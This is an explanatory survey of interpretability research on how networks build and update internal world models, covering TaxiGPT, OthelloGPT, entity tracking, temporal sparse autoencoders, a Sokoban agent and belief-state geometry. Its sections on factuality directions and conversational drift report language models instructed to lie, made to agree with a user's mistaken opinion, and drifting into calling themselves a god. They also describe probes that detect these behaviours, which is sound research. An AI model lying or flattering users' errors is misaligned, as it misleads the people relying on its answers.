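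Beckmann and colleagues therefore propose asking how a network models its world instead of whether it has a world model. For TaxiGPT, this means testing separately whether it has an accurate map of the streets, tracks its position, predicts legal moves and heads towards its destination. A single yes-or-no answer would not show that TaxiGPT has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. The results would also help in choosing a remedy, because a network with a bad map would need different training from one that loses track of its position.

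### The order in which these abilities develop

These abilities also develop at different times. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller version of TaxiGPT, with a 384-dimensional residual stream, and tested it at 12 points during training. The table shows five of those points.

| Training steps | Intersections with all legal moves correct | Compass error | Intersections located reliably | Rides without illegal moves |
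|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% |

After 1,500 training steps, the network already represented direction roughly, and its intersection directions mostly encoded the correct legal moves. But it could reliably locate the taxi at fewer than one in ten intersections. It seems to have learned groups of intersections with the same legal moves before it learned to distinguish the intersections within each group. This helps explain why the network represents such intersections close together. The groups help it predict the next move early in training, and later they limit the damage from errors. These results come from one training run, so other networks might learn in a different order.

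The compression score was misleading here too. It was already 0.404 after 200 steps, when more than 98% of rides included at least one illegal move. Two routes can get the same score because the network accepts the same wrong continuations after both.

### How training data and objectives affect the map

Beckmann and colleagues used the same tests to compare five taxi networks. In the table, "next token" means a network learned only to predict the next item in the sequence.

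| Training data and objective | Intersections located reliably | Teleportation usually works | Next intersection found by probe | Success with adversarial detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, next token | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, next token | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, next token, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, next token, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
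| Random walks, next latent, small | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The training data made the largest difference. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent fits the two networks trained on shortest paths much better than it fits TaxiGPT, although those two networks still had a working goal compass. Their low scores may be partly due to the method used to read positions. In a separate test of the first network, a trained probe located the taxi 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. However, edits along the probe's directions worked less well, so the best directions for reading a position are not always the best for changing it.

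The small random-walk networks navigated better than the large one, though their maps were not clearly better. They lost track of the taxi less often, but they also trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so their size may not be the reason.

The last network in the table comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their method adds a second task to ordinary training. A small extra network, the dynamics model D, receives the transformer's final activations h(t) and the next token x(t+1), and predicts the next activations:

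ĥ(t+1) = D(h(t), x(t+1))

Training penalises differences between the predicted activations ĥ(t+1) and those the transformer produces, and between the token predictions that each leads to. The transformer can reduce these penalties by making its activations easier to predict from one step to the next. After training, it runs without the extra network.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, h(t) contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. We can calculate the probabilities of the next token from h(t). For each possible next token, D gives the next activations, from which we can calculate the probabilities of the token after that. We can repeat this to the end of the sequence without using the history again. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee that h(t) contains all this information, because a transformer can look up earlier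 tokens whenever it needs them.

The theorem does not guarantee a compact map, because activations that stored the entire history would also satisfy it. The evidence for compactness comes from the taxi data, where next-latent training reduced the effective dimension of the activations from 160.1 to 52.7. It also raised the share of valid routes from 97.0% to 98.7%, and from 85% to 95% with random detours. Training a transformer to predict several future tokens gave the same result on detours and an effective dimension of 57.7, so much of the benefit may come from predicting further ahead.

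Beckmann and colleagues found that next-latent training improved the representation of streets most, as expected from an objective that rewards predicting the next state. The network trained this way lost track of the taxi at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the small next-token network, but its success rate on adversarial detours was only one percentage point higher.

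## How internal states change over time, and why this is hard to model

Next-latent training gives a transformer a helper network that predicts its next activations. An ordinary transformer has no such helper, so to learn how its internal state changes, researchers have to compare activations from different points in a run. They can do this in two ways, and the results mean different things.

### Two clocks in one activation log

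A transformer's activation log is a grid, with one vector h(t, l) for each position t in the sequence and each layer l. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure change in both directions:

Δtime = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

Δlayer = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

We can measure the distance between activations at neighbouring positions in the same layer, or at neighbouring layers in the same position. In OthelloGPT, the first is the distance between the activations after one move and those after the next. The second is the distance between successive stages of processing a single move.

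The world changes on the position clock, because discs flip from one move to the next. A transition rule on this clock would be a function F with

h(t, l) ≈ F(h(t − 1, l), x(t))

where x(t) is the latest move. Given activations that encode a board, F would return activations that encode the next board. But a transformer does not compute F. It computes each vector from the layer below, at the same position and all earlier ones:

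h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + f(h(1, l − 1), …, h(t, l − 1))

We therefore already have an exact rule for the layer clock, since the network's weights determine f. However, this rule describes changes in 512 numbers rather than in a board. To find a rule about the world on the layer clock, we would look for a network that applies events one after another across its layers. Suppose a text says that someone put a watch in a box and then took out a peach. An early layer might represent the box with the watch added, and a later layer might represent it with the peach also removed.

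### Why reading every state does not reveal the rule

Suppose a probe decodes the Othello board perfectly from a network's activations after every move. The readings follow the rules of the game, but we already knew those rules and used them to label the probe's training data. The readings would be the same whether the network updated its previous board or rebuilt the board from the full list of moves each time.

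The choice of labels can also hide the rule. OthelloGPT represents discs as "mine" and "yours", and these labels swap whenever the turn passes to the other player. The table shows what happens when Black plays a move that flips one white disc.

| Square | Actual change | Label before the move | Label after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disc | Empty to black | Empty | Yours |
| Flipped disc | White to black | Yours | Yours |
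| Other black discs | None | Mine | Yours |
| Other white discs | None | Yours | Mine |

*From States to Dynamics* examined 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, with an average of about 25 other discs on the board. When the turn changes, every disc's label changes except the flipped disc's. Such a move therefore changes two squares but about 26 labels, so most of the change in a probe's readings comes from the change of turn.

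To isolate the effect of flipping, the study compared two legal moves from the same position, only one of which flipped a chosen disc. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" on that disc differed by 14.0 on average between the two moves, which corresponds to a millionfold difference in the odds. The board encoded in the activations therefore follows the flipping rule very closely. The comparison does not show how the network works out which discs to flip.

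### Detecting broken rules in OthelloGPT

The same study also tested what happens inside the network when a move breaks a rule. It distinguishes three kinds of illegal move:

- placing a disc on an occupied square
- placing a disc on an empty square without enclosing any of the opponent's discs
- placing a disc where only the other player could legally move

OthelloGPT rarely makes illegal moves on its own. When the researchers let it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predicted probabilities, 885 contained only legal moves. They therefore created violations by replacing one move in a legal game and leaving the others unchanged.

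Linear probes on the sixth layer could recognise these violations after the network had received the illegal move. A probe that separated legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94. Another classified each move as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, and was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares, which is surprising because a move to an occupied square repeats an earlier token and can be spotted without knowing the colour of any disc.

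These probes learned from labelled violations. The study also tried a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves, only a measure of how far the activations travel on the position clock:

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

Here z(t) is the residual stream after move t. Typical step lengths vary over the course of a game, so the detector compares each step with the same move number in legal games:

g(t) = −(d(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

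Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation of the step length at move t. The minus sign makes g positive for steps shorter than average, which the detector treats as a sign of an illegal move. For example, if legal steps at move 20 have an average length of 18 and a standard deviation of 2, a step of length 15 gets g = 1.5.

The final score compares the four values of g that start at the suspect move with the four before it:

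S(t) = √2 × (average of g(t) to g(t + 3) − average of g(t − 4) to g(t − 1))

If the first average is 0.7 and the second is −0.1, the score is about 1.13. The detector can assess a move only after three more moves.

On raw activations, S(t) distinguished illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68. The AUROC was higher for moves that enclosed nothing (0.76) than for moves to occupied squares (0.60). The researchers then measured the steps in the feature strengths of eight sparse autoencoders instead. The best, a gated sparse autoencoder, raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75. That figure may be slightly too high, because they selected the autoencoder on the same 500 games used for the reported score.

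The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap a lot. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the raw detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. The result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not edit the activations to test whether step length affects the network's moves.

It is also unclear why illegal moves produce shorter steps. The number of changed labels does not explain it. Flipped discs keep their "yours" label, so a legal move changes fewer labels than an illegal move that adds a disc and flips nothing. If step length depended on the number of changed labels, such illegal moves should produce longer steps.

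Language models sometimes show a similar pattern. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, Furuya and Tanimura found that activations tended to move further during correct solutions to mathematical problems than during incorrect ones. The difference was spread across many of the higher layers on the position clock but concentrated in a few on the layer clock. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, showed little difference on either clock.

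Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tried to identify correct answers from the speed, acceleration and curvature of a model's path through its layers. Speed worked best, but no measure was reliable across tasks. They had more success with a small recurrent network that received the full displacement vectors, which contain the direction of each change as well as its size. A single distance measures only the size, so it can't show which properties changed.

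### Language models that work out a state only when asked

Language models may not keep an internal map that they update after every event. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

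If the model kept track of every box as it read, its activations at the final word should encode where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained one set of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B to identify which box held each object, and another to identify only whether each object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was less than 30% accurate, with chance at about 12%. The second set was nearly 90% accurate, with chance at 50%. The activations therefore encoded the contents of the box in question, but showed little sign of what was in the other six.

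The model could still have updated that one box step by step from layer to layer. In that case, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best at earlier layers, and probes for its final contents at later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order. They also could not decode the intermediate contents at the phrases that describe each change. They conclude that the model collects the relevant information from the whole text in parallel once it reaches the question.

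A network can track a changing state by storing it and updating it at each step, or by working it out from the earlier text when needed, much as a bank could add up your transactions whenever you ask instead of storing your balance. Both methods can give the right answer. Attention makes the second easy for a transformer, because all the earlier text remains available at every step.

CodeLlama's way of adding up changes is also crude. When an object is removed, the model marks the object's word with a "remove tag", which makes it less likely to name that object later. When Tang and colleagues located this tag with probes and erased it, the model began to list the removed object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. The tag therefore seems to record that the object is gone, but not which box it was removed from.

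This shortcut always works in the original texts because there is only one object of each kind. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it should fail and tested the model on 300 texts for each. The last two columns show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is in a different box | The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
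| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 66%, 73% and 24% of CodeLlama's failures, respectively. The last figure is lower because the model also has to account for the order of the two events, and erasing a tag does not help with that. A network that applied a transition rule to each event in turn would get the order right automatically.

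The larger model almost never failed when an object came back, so it must handle order better in some way. Both models are from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed a representation of all the boxes in another form, just as linear probes trained on black and white labels missed OthelloGPT's board.

Other networks come closer to updating a state. Small models trained on purpose-built tracking tasks have learned to combine changes layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had less need to do this because the texts name every object that moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that TaxiGPT computes the taxi's position from its own recent estimates. A taxi route never names the intersections along the way, so TaxiGPT cannot look up the position in its input.

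### Directions that turn from layer to layer

Even when a network represents a property throughout a run, the direction that encodes it may change. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens from layer to layer in *Representations in Motion*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, which gave one "factuality direction" for honest answers and one for lies.

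The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separate. They began to diverge at about the ninth layer and were almost opposite in the late layers. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It also appeared in a task unrelated to truth, in which the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view.

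Yang and colleagues interpret this as a rotation, in which the model first retrieves a fact and then transforms it to suit the instruction. But two features with fixed directions could produce the same measurements. Let u be the direction for "this statement is true" and w the direction for "the answer will be 'true'", and suppose they are perpendicular and of length 1. When the model is honest, true statements have both features, so the factuality direction is au + bw, where a and b are the strengths of the features. When the model lies, true statements get the answer "false", so the direction is au − bw. The cosine similarity between the two directions is

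(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

Before the model has settled on an answer, we might expect a = 3 and b = 1, which gives a similarity of 0.8. With equal strengths the similarity is 0, and with a = 1 and b = 3 it is −0.8. The measured direction appears to rotate even though u and w stay fixed, and we cannot distinguish this from a true rotation using the similarities alone.

A probe fitted to honest answers at a late layer could classify true statements as false when the model is lying. A probe fitted the same way at an earlier layer might work well whether the model is told to answer honestly or to lie.

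Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause by copying the outputs of selected attention heads from runs with the lying instruction into honest runs. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers was enough to shift the model's answers towards the lie and rotate the factuality direction. Copying random heads had almost no effect on either. They conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation makes the model lie.

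The way activations change across layers can also reveal whether a model is answering honestly or attempting to lie. A simple classifier that tracked three directions across all layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Accuracy fell to 77% on instructions with unfamiliar wording.

### Readings that flip during a conversation

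Directions can also become unreliable at later positions in the context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality probe to Gemma 3 27B using simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe uses the activations at the word "yes" or "no" to score how factual that answer appears. They subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score to get a margin, which should be positive.

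After a very short prompt, in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few inverted answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. It may have learned only to detect which answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on examples that included opposite day, so that it had to use a direction that worked in both settings.

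The new probe also failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and came to describe itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its readings reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95% in each conversation, while its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero.

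This could mean that the network changed how it encodes factuality, so the old direction no longer means the same thing, or that it kept the encoding but now represents different claims as true. A complete change of encoding is unlikely, because the probe still worked on general questions.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which the model represents what is true for the role it is playing. When the conversation was an argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. They changed much less after the model wrote a science fiction story, where the pretence was explicit. It also made little difference whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had pasted in someone else's.

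The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version. In a separate experiment, adding the same direction to the activations sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. The study covers only a few conversations and does not identify the mechanism behind the changes. The main probe reads the activations after the answer, so its results cannot show that this representation caused the answer.

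### Sparse autoencoders that ignore the order of events

Sparse autoencoders do not need labels, but they have a related weakness. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the standard training method treats every position in a text as a separate example. It adds up a penalty R for the features active at each position. In Bayesian terms, such a penalty expresses a prior belief about which features are likely:

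P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

Here z₁ to z_T are the feature strengths at each position, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features at one position are independent of those at the next. The formula also assumes that the typical number of active features stays the same throughout a text.

Language model activations violate both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them grows as a text goes on, and that a combination of the activations at the previous 500 positions could account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one. Combining so many vectors automatically produces some of this fit, but the real activations had much more structure over time than artificial data without such changes.

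Enough data can override a prior. For example, standard autoencoders recovered most of OthelloGPT's board, although each board depends heavily on the one before. The assumption is a bigger problem when the number of features an autoencoder may use is too small for the shape of the activations. Lubana and colleagues prove that the autoencoder must then switch between different sets of features even for some points that lie close together. A smooth change in the network can therefore look like a series of jumps.

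Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into two parts:

x(t) = x_p(t) + x_n(t)

An attention layer builds the predictable part, x_p, from earlier activations, and a sparse autoencoder describes the novel part, x_n. Only the novel part has to be independent over time. On Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as standard autoencoders, and its predictable part followed slow changes much more closely than they did. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed when a new event began.

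Lubana and colleagues also applied the method to the word grids of Park and colleagues, which a model can learn only from its prompt. The predictable part showed the grid clearly, but standard autoencoders showed it only partially. When the researchers replaced one word's predictable part with that of another word on the grid, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of nine words, while the same edit with standard autoencoders never worked.

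The method separates old information from new, but it does not supply a transition rule. The predictable part is not a forecast, because the attention layer uses the current activation vector, which it is supposed to predict, to select the earlier vectors it combines. The method also worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, where the novel part came to dominate.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another method whose features change smoothly within a text. When the researchers joined four unrelated texts, including a biology question and a letter by Charles Darwin, most of the strongest features switched on or off at the boundaries between texts. A few stayed active in later texts unrelated to them, which suggests that the model itself had kept some of the old context.

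### A recurrent agent whose plans can be read and edited

Changes in internal state are much easier to study in some networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad move can make a puzzle impossible. The agent learned from rewards alone and has no component designed to simulate the game.

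The agent's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move, using the same weights each time. Unlike a transformer, it therefore computes each memory state from the previous one.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side. The probes predicted this far better from the agent's memory than from the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

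The agent built these plans gradually, extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plans decoded from its memory became more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

The plans also control what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size in random directions.

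| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random edit | Route of a box | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of a transition rule in the weights of a similar agent. Individual numbers in the agent's memory stand for directions. If the "right" number is high at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The weights pass this activity on to the next square to the right, so they encode that a push moves a box by one square. At walls and other obstacles, negative values stop the route, and they can spread back along it and erase its last few steps.

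Taufeeque and colleagues also used this account to predict how to change the agent's abilities. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, it could keep longer routes stable and solved a 40 × 40 level.

Much of this clarity comes from the agent's design. Its memory has a fixed place for every square, and what happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours. The agent also sees the whole board at every step, so it has to work out future states but does not have to remember the current one, whereas OthelloGPT and TaxiGPT have to keep track of the current state rather than work out future ones. Recurrence is not essential for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a non-recurrent network.

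### Obstacles to finding the rule in a transformer

To learn F from a transformer's log, we would train a second network to predict each activation vector from the previous one and the latest token. For a model like CodeLlama, the previous vector would not contain the location of most objects, so we would also have to give F all the earlier activations. F would then no longer describe how one state turns into the next.

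A small prediction error would also be weak evidence that F tracks changes in the world state. Most of an activation vector may reflect context that changes slowly, so F could be accurate on average by copying that context forward, yet still miss the few directions that encode a flipped disc or a moved object.

We would also need to know that our readout means the same thing throughout the log. In Othello, we can check this after every move by comparing the readout with the true board, which an ordinary program can track. Conversations usually have no such record, so if a probe's reading changes halfway through, we may be unable to tell whether the represented world has changed or the probe has stopped working. Artificial data from a known random process avoid this problem, because we can use probability theory to calculate how an ideal observer's beliefs should change with each new token.

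## Theories that predict the shape of internal maps from the data

One theory, belief-state geometry, uses an ideal observer's beliefs to predict how a network's activations are arranged. Another uses how often words occur together in ordinary text to predict the shapes formed by a language model's representations of months, years and places.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has a state that the observer never sees. At each step it moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and it emits a token. An observer who knows the probabilities but sees only the tokens can rarely be certain of the state. The observer can at best form a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state given the tokens so far.

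*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C, one associated with each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 or one of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each.

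We can collect these numbers in one matrix T(x) for each token x. Each entry is the probability that the process moves from one given state to another and emits x. This is the matrix for A:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85. If the row vector η holds the current belief, the belief after token x is

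η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator adds up the entries of ηT(x), which gives the probability of seeing x at all.

Suppose we start with no idea of the state, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the next token is A. Multiplying η by T(A) gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing by their sum, 0.333, gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the same steps with T(B) give (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The same tokens in the opposite order give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because the latest token is the best evidence about the current state.

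Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for complete ignorance. Updating on A maps the triangle onto a smaller one, with corners at (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59). Updating on B or C gives a similar triangle near another corner. There are 3 possible beliefs after one token, 9 after two and 59,049 after ten. Since every belief results from an update on A, B or C, the full set of beliefs consists of three shrunken and distorted copies of itself. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, which makes the set a fractal.

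### Finding the fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. They then calculated the ideal belief b for every input and used linear regression to fit

b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the residual stream at the last layer. The fitted map projects 64 dimensions onto the plane of the triangle. The projected activations formed a picture very close to the predicted fractal.

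A regression from 64 dimensions might produce any picture, so the researchers repeated it with the beliefs shuffled among the inputs. The shuffled beliefs still formed the same fractal, but the regression now mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the original regression to 20% of the data, it also worked on the other 80%. Earlier in training, the fractal was blurred or absent.

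Experiments on Mess3 cannot show that the network represents more than its next-token prediction, because the three next-token probabilities determine the whole belief. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.11 + 0.66η₁, where η₁ is the belief in state 1, and the same formula relates the other two tokens to the other two states.

For this reason Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer who knows that a new triple has begun makes the same prediction for the second bit whether the first was 0 or 1, but needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them share a next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs read from the transformer matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances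 between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31).

The regression found this geometry only when it received the activations of all the layers together, not from any single layer. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer only has to produce the next token, so distinctions that matter only for later tokens can disappear before that layer. The theory predicts which beliefs a good predictor has to distinguish, but not where in the network they will be.

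It is also unclear whether training leads to exactly these beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 similar transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original. The error in the decoded beliefs kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, and so did the prediction error. But in one network trained for 100 times as long as the original, the belief error eventually rose again and started to level off.

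Farrugia-Roberts points out that a transformer of finite size cannot express the ideal beliefs exactly. Its activations might instead approach a nearby arrangement that the transformer can express, passing close to the ideal one on the way. Farrugia-Roberts expected the levelling off before it appeared because of this simple account, but the account did not match the measured curve in detail.

### Worlds with several parts

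A belief about N hidden states takes N − 1 numbers to describe, since the last probability follows from the others. In a board game where both players see everything, the board position determines what can happen next, so each position is a state. Shai and colleagues note that this would explain why networks trained on moves represent the board. But a shape with one corner for every possible board would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has.

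In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) propose that networks save space by forming a separate belief about each part of the world. Suppose a world consists of two switches. A joint belief about their four combinations takes three numbers, while separate beliefs take two. If the switches are independent and are on with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, we can multiply the separate probabilities to recover those of the four combinations (0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08). But if we know only that both switches are on or both are off, with equal probability, the separate beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5, which omits the fact that the switches always agree.

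A joint belief over N parts with d states each takes dᴺ − 1 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part take N(d − 1) in total. The separate beliefs lose no information as long as the parts stay independent once the observer has seen the tokens. In that case, the theory predicts that the activations will occupy N(d − 1) dimensions, with each part in its own subspace at right angles to the others.

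To test this, Shai and colleagues ran five processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3. At each step they combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that the token had parts. Each process needed two dimensions, so they predicted 10 dimensions if the network held separate beliefs about the processes and 242 if it held a joint one. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations was about 100 before training and settled at 11. The same happened in a network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for a joint belief. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular.

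Shai and colleagues then deliberately made the separate form inaccurate by replacing a share of the tokens with random ones. The observer cannot tell which tokens are random, and a given token is good evidence about all five processes or about none, so beliefs about the processes become linked. Networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the share of random tokens. With a large share, they later spread into more dimensions and improved their predictions, but with 20% they stayed close to the separate form throughout. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards dividing the world into parts, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

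Their experiments did not include Othello, but OthelloGPT may fit their account. Each of the board's 64 squares has three possible contents, so a separate belief about each square would take 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions, which fits easily into OthelloGPT's 512. Probes did find two useful directions per square. The squares do not change independently, since whether a disc flips depends on the discs around it. A square-by-square representation still loses no information, because the observer always knows the board for certain.

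### Searching for belief triangles in Gemma

Nobody knows the hidden process behind natural language, so there are no ideal beliefs to compare with a language model's activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore searched Gemma-2-9B for the shape alone. Levinson grouped features with related directions from the 16,384 in a sparse autoencoder at one layer. For each group, Levinson used a small network to describe the activations as mixtures of a few extreme points, the way a point in a triangle is a mixture of the corners. Thirteen groups fitted well, eleven as triangles and two as shapes with four corners. On an artificial process with five known parts, the same method had recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

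A triangle can also appear when the network isn't representing a belief. For example, three features that each mark a different kind of text, such as instructions, advertising and lists of metadata, may span a triangle when plotted together. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If the position in the triangle is a real mixture, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does.

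Levinson compared the two predictions on 50 tokens for each group, once for activations near the corners and once for those in the interior. Three groups passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two passed both, so five passed at least one. As a control, Levinson formed groups of random features. Only three of these looked enough like triangles to test, and none passed.

Passing this test is limited evidence for beliefs. A position in a triangle takes two numbers to specify, so it may outperform a single feature merely because it combines information from several. The random groups failed the test, which makes this explanation less likely, but there were only three.

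One of the five groups also responded to intervention. Its corners seemed to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. When Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner, another language model judged that the continuation matched that corner's description 42% of the time, compared with 15% to 36% for the random groups. But the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unedited text. Inside the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most, position predicted nothing and the best single feature did better. Levinson treats the results as preliminary and wants datasets in which the hidden variable is known.

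### Sequences that training never covered

Belief-state geometry assumes that a network predicts its training data almost as well as possible. This assumption does not help on inputs unlike the training data. Mohammadpour and Franke made this point in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (September 2026) with an experiment on very small transformers.

The data consisted of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol stood for a cause and two for its effects, and each could have the value plus or minus. An effect had the same value as its cause with probability p. Each of the three contexts had its own six symbols and its own p of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

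An ideal observer adds up the evidence as log-odds. If p is 0.8, one plus effect makes a plus cause four times as likely as a minus cause. Two plus effects make it 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely, a probability of 94%. If the two effects disagree, their evidence cancels and the probability is 50%.

In one context, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects. The ideal observer's answer there is still 94% or 50%, but a network could give any other answer without making more errors in training. The analysis therefore gives no reason to expect the right answer from the network.

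The 45 networks they trained, with about 4,000 parameters each, mostly gave it anyway. Their error on the untrained cases was about ten times their overall error, but far below that of random guessing. In all three contexts, one direction in the networks' representations of the symbols separated causes from effects, and another separated plus from minus. This let the networks add up evidence in the same way in every context, including for the combination they had not been trained on. Mohammadpour and Franke had expected this from how transformers represent similar tokens, so their prediction relied on an assumption about the network as well as one about the data.

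### Why months form a circle

The symmetry theory does not need a known hidden process. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table with one row and one column for each word. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that a pair of nearby words in the text consists of i and j. Each entry of the co-occurrence matrix M is

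M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

The entry is 0 if the two words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and 1/1.5, or about 0.67, if they occur together twice that often.

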